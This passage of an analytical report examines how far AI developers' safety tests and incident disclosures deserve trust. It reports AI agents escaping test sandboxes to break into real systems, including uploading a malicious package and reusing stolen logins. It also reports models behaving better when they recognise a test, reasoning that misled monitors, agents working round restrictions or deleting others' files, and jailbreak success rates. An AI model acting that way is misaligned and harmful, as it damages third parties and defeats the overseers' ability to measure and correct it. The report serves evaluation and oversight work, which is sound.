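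When developers instead ask staff how much faster a model makes them, the answers are likely to be too high. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The same mistake that makes a product look more useful in a sales pilot makes a model look more dangerous in a safety test, so there it favours caution. A developer can still dismiss high estimates by arguing that its staff always exaggerate, but this would be more convincing if it decided how much to lower the estimates before seeing them.

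METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR, which had access to non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been low, but someone reading only Anthropic's report would have had to trust the company on that.

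### Incidents that testing missed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, as its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth incident from January that the first search had missed.

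All four happened in cybersecurity exercises that the same outside partner had built. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

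Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, varying the evidence that the systems were real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and its reasoning biased, and that the company should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The first account relied on the model's own explanation of its behavior, which is also a weakness of user surveys.

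Tests before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had also shown its most concerning behaviour only after the company began using it internally, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic had allowed 24 hours to review the model's conduct before wider internal use, which is too short to test long-running tasks. In the four incidents, single runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

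Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, which found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is useful evidence that such incidents were rare, although Anthropic used its own model to look for its models' misconduct. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated.

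### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They can often see it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it there.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of real situations of a certain kind, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate of harm is 2%. If the next version is just as harmful in real situations but recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, and the model appears ten times safer. Running more tests would not correct the error.

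Developers have reported several cases of models suspecting that they were being tested. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. According to Upstox, Anthropic reported that such suspicion had a "moderate effect" on Opus 4.6, generally making it better behaved. Anthropic argued that it could still find important problems because it also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in real pilot deployments. Mythos 5's conduct a few months later weakens that argument in general, though it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6.

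The newest evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the 30% may overstate how often they would attack a real system. But Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated, so a model that says it is in a simulation isn't guaranteed to behave better outside one.

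In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a separate case in its own testing. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests. Testers could separate this effect from real improvement by comparing results from invented scenarios with results from replays of ordinary work from real deployments, which are harder to recognise as tests.

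### How far developers' disclosures deserve trust

One reason not to rely on developers is that some incidents came to light late. Anthropic took seven months to find the January intrusion. In July 2026, another Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known for months, without disclosing it, that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. If Moody is right, the wiki case damages trust more than late detection does, because OpenAI knew about the incident and didn't disclose it.

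Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism carries weight because he knew how the company produced its reports, but a complaint about culture doesn't show that any particular result is false.

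Anthropic's own disclosures are the best evidence on the other side. In October 2026 it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It also called Mythos 5's conduct in the British institute's test "a severe form of dishonesty". Like a vendor's unfavourable pilot, these findings are more credible than a clean report would be. But Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so candour may help its reputation. It also began searching for such actions only after OpenAI's disclosure drew attention to the problem.

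Comparing companies by the number of incidents they disclose would penalise those that search most thoroughly. If one developer searches all its transcripts and reports ten incidents, while another searches a tenth of its own and reports two, the second probably has the worse record, with an estimated 20 incidents in total.

### What outside testers have added

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, tests models from several developers. In July 2026 it found that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, whose developer rejected it. The institute, though independent, had made the same sort of mistake as Anthropic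 and its partner by leaving internet access open. It then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Outside testers can also miss misconduct. UK AISI uses an AI monitor to count how often models break the rules of its tests, and presents the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Many developers' reports would be easier to interpret if the developers stated as clearly whether their results are likely to be too high or too low.

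METR has worked mainly by checking developers' arguments. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, found the evidence clearly presented and reasonably complete, and thought the redactions were justified on balance. It also received an unredacted copy of the report on Opus 4.6 (METR (2026)). This access did not oblige METR to agree, since it rejected the argument about automated research.

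In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of many developers' models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
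|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, but not the gap between either model and Grok. Google's results range from 8% to 63%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how it will behave.

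The tracker also tests safeguards against misuse, and reports that a single attempt has a 2.9% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards and a 6.2% chance of getting past Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, someone would have about a 50% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards within 24 tries and Neon's within 11. Counting repeated attempts is the more cautious way to measure safeguards, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, although reporting the best of many attempts can overstate a model's abilities. In practice, a developer may notice the attempts and block the account before one succeeds.

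Gray Swan writes and runs the tests and keeps the questions private. Keeping them private stops developers from training on the answers, but makes it harder for outsiders to check what counts as cheating. As a security company, Gray Swan benefits when customers worry about these risks, although that gives it no obvious reason to favour OpenAI over Google.

### Access, money and legal powers

An outside tester can check only what it has permission or power to see. METR wants independent investigators of an incident to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, a process that may take weeks or months (The Decoder). Anthropic's agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents comes fairly close to this. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially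 lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its tests covered the models' written reasoning. METR says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. This arrangement is better than a contract that lets a vendor block a whole report, but a developer could still withhold the evidence that would make a criticism persuasive.

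Governments have gained powers that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. The Next Web reported that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped their test environments. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts pre-release tests outside the Act. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to police the kind of testing in which the agents escaped.

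American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The act defines these incidents narrowly, so the intrusions might not have qualified. The deadline also starts at discovery, so it would not have exposed the January case any sooner. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

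| Check | What the checker can see | Who pays for the check |
|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews and investigations | Non-public documents, transcripts or models, by agreement | Mainly METR's donors |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | British taxpayers |
| European Commission | Models and documents it can demand by law | European taxpayers |
| California's law | Developers' published reports and incident notices | Developers pay for the tests |
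| Gray Swan's tracker | Responses from released models | Gray Swan |

METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. Free access creates a milder dependence than payment would, since a developer can decline to renew it after a harsh review. The Commission's legal power removes that threat, but its evaluators will need enough skill and time to use that power well.

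### Whether pilots are a fair comparison

A developer could object that office pilots are a poor guide to safety testing. A vendor loses little if its drafting tool saves three minutes instead of thirty, but a developer whose model helped to cause a catastrophe could be ruined, and its staff would face the same danger as everyone else. Developers' testers watch what models do instead of surveying satisfied users, and can repeat a test on identical copies. A random sample of ordinary tasks would also be a bad way to find the rare and extreme behaviour they are looking for. Developers also regularly publish findings that embarrass them, which few of the vendors in pilots did.

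Much of this is true, and it means that numbers from pilots can't be applied to safety tests. Neither the ratio of 1.27 from medical trials nor the gap between advertised and measured savings for note-takers shows how much to discount a safety result. Even the direction of the bias differs between tests, since a staff survey may exaggerate a danger that a small trial misses.

The point about incentives is weaker. Fear of ruin does give developers a reason to test, but the same fear hasn't stopped drug companies from sponsoring trials that favour their products. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, and the catastrophe may never happen, whereas delaying a release loses sales immediately. Competition makes this worse, because a careful developer may lose customers to a careless one.

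Searching for extreme behaviour also gives the tester's choices more influence over the result. One confirmed intrusion proves that a model can break into real systems, whoever ran the test, but a failure to find one may reflect which scenarios the testers thought of, how well they prompted the model and how long they let it run. By the rule of three, even 10,000 realistic runs without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000, and a popular model may run 10,000 tasks in minutes.

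A developer can measure how well its testers find faults by giving them a model that colleagues have deliberately trained to have some. If the testers find only six of ten planted faults, a clean result on the real model is weaker evidence of safety than if they had found all ten. An outside body should choose the faults, and the developer should publish how many its testers missed. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training, so the share found would probably overstate how many real faults the testers would catch.
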